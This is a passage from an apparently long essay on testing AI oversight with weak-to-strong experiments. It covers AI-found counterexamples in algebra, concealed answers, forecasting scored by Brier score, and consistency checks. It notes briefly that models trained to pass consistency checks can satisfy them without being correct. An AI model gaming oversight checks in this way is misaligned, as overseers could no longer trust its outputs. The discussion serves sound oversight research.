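*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extends the construction to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Claude can't have recalled this answer from a published proof, because none existed. Two days later, John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) described asking Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude replied that there had been no such discovery and the problem was still open.

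Claude did, however, learn algebra from people. Van den Essen, who had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, found it unclear how Alpöge had arrived at the counterexample. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows how someone could have reached a counterexample with very elementary mathematics. The necessary ideas were in the human literature, though no person had put them together.

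Another system solved a related problem with less help. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) concerns a conjecture about averages of polynomials in normally distributed variables. A user told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether the Gaussian moments conjecture might therefore have a small counterexample. ChatGPT produced one in four variables without further human input. After seeing it, Claude Fable 5 found another in three variables.

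These answers were derivable in the sense used in earlier sections. They show that a model can have a skill that goes beyond the answers people have written down, which the case for withholding only the answers depends on. They don't show how well that skill would respond to flawed labels if the model had learned mathematics without people.

### The checkability dilemma

The Jacobian result would make a poor test of oversight because it is so easy to check. A weak-to-strong experiment needs correct answers to score the student and measure the ceiling. If people can get those answers by checking the model's work, they could have supervised the model in the same way, so they aren't weak supervisors in the relevant sense. If they can't check the work, the experiment lacks the answers it needs. Tasks on which models surpass people therefore seem unsuitable for testing oversight in either case.

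Researchers who study unsolved questions have run into the same problem. *UQ* (2025) describes a collection of questions with no known answers, along with automatic "validators" that judge whether a model's answer looks right. To test the validators, the researchers had to use a stand-in task, Humanity's Last Exam, which is a difficult test with an answer key. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) proposes to judge solutions to research-level mathematics problems by their consequences, but measuring how often such a judge is right also requires some problems with known solutions.

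Contrary to the dilemma's assumption, someone may be able to check an answer that the supervisor can't check while supervising. The experimenter may know something that the supervisor doesn't, or everyone may learn the answer later.

### Concealing the answer from the supervisor

The gender test already works this way. The researchers withheld the bloggers' own reports of their gender from the annotators, then compared the annotators' answers with those reports. The method suits any question whose answer is on record but hard to infer from the evidence the supervisor sees. Its weakness is that such supervisors may mostly lack information rather than skill.

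An experiment in mathematics could use supervisors who lack skill. Many of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check. An experimenter could remove the Lean code and ask people from outside the field to judge the written arguments. The experimenter would also need flawed arguments, which could be made by altering a step so that the proof is no longer valid. A student model would train on the people's verdicts and a ceiling model on the computer's.

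These supervisors would see the whole argument, and they would make real human mistakes about work beyond their ability. They would still count as weak even though a computer could have helped them, as long as that help stayed out of the experiment. The same is true of every weak supervisor in this research. A stronger objection is that the design only covers work a computer can check, whereas overseers most need help with work it can't. The student would also have to be unable to run Lean, or it could check the proofs itself instead of learning from its supervisors.

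### Waiting for the outcome

When a model forecasts the winner of next year's election, the answer can't have leaked into its training text, because nobody knows it yet. Hassabis's 1911 test, by contrast, requires the experimenter to remove a known answer from the training text. After the election, the experimenter learns the correct answer without having to be a good forecaster.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (o − p)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The same PGR formula applies. If the supervisors score 0.20, the student 0.17 and the ceiling model 0.15, the student has recovered 0.03 of a gap of 0.05, or 60%.

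The best human forecasters may no longer be weak enough to serve as supervisors in these tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. The margin had been about 20 points a year earlier. This leaves almost no gap between supervisors and models to recover, so ordinary members of the public would make better supervisors in these tests.

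Human answers can also leak into a forecasting test through the question. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, and that price is a good summary of human opinion. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price on these questions, and that none reliably beat it. An experimenter should therefore withhold the price from the student.

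Researchers have run both halves of such an experiment separately. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) used the human crowd as the supervisor by training small Qwen models to match the market prices of 512 Polymarket questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But Levy also scored the models against the prices, so the result can't show whether the trained model became better than the crowd.

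Levy preferred prices because a single outcome is a noisy label. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but training on one roll that comes up six rewards a model for saying 100%. To measure how much this noise affects learning, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and replaced each answer with the result of a weighted coin flip, so an answer of 30 had a 30% chance of becoming "yes". In one run the model learned almost as well as from the true answers. In another it learned little more than the required format.

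Others have since successfully trained models on outcomes, which an experimenter would have to do to establish the ceiling. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that this training produced more accurate forecasts than those of much larger models that lacked it. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with web searches limited to pages from before each question's cutoff. The model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256 on a variant of the Brier score), and its lead over its rivals was largest on questions where the crowd was undecided.

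A full test would train one copy of a model on people's forecasts and another on outcomes, then score both on later events. It would need many questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% scores only 0.01 better on average than a forecast of 60%, while the difference on a single question varies by about 0.09 by chance. Distinguishing the two forecasts with reasonable confidence therefore takes about 340 independent questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that generated 1,499 questions, so a test of this size is feasible.

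Forecasting could also help separate skills from demonstrations. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out that detailed, correct records of people's reasoning about future events are scarce, so researchers use reinforcement learning. An experimenter could compare a model that learned forecasting from outcomes with an equally accurate one that learned from forecasters' written reasoning, much like the matched comparison in chess.

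Most events that resolve in time for an experiment are minor and near-term. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, makes this complaint about ForecastBench in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean toward the shortest horizons. An overseer who asks whether a program will cause harm over ten years would have to wait ten years to learn the answer.

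Some questions never get a confirmed answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of whether electing one party would harm the economy. The economy may do badly after the party wins, but voters may have chosen it because the economy was already failing, and nobody can rerun the election. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. In a weak-to-strong version, people would judge the effect of a decision from the saved position alone, and the experimenter would get the correct answer from hundreds of replays.

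### Looking for contradictions

People can look for contradictions in a model's answers even if the correct answers will never be known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this method to superhuman game-playing programs and to GPT-4's forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one of those estimates must be off by at least 15 points, and anyone can see this without knowing what will happen.

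Such checks set a minimum for a model's error but no maximum. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question and to its opposite is consistent but shows no knowledge of the outcomes. Wen and colleagues' annotators were perfectly consistent in their guesses about bloggers, yet 40% of those guesses were wrong. The 2023 study found that more consistent programs weren't necessarily stronger, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites earlier work in which models that answered reworded questions consistently were hardly more accurate than others. A consistency score therefore can't replace the strong ceiling in the formula for PGR.

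The checks also lose their value once training rewards a model for passing them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. ICM searches for labels that agree with one another, so their agreement afterward is not evidence that they are correct. Checks that the search did not use could still expose some mistakes.
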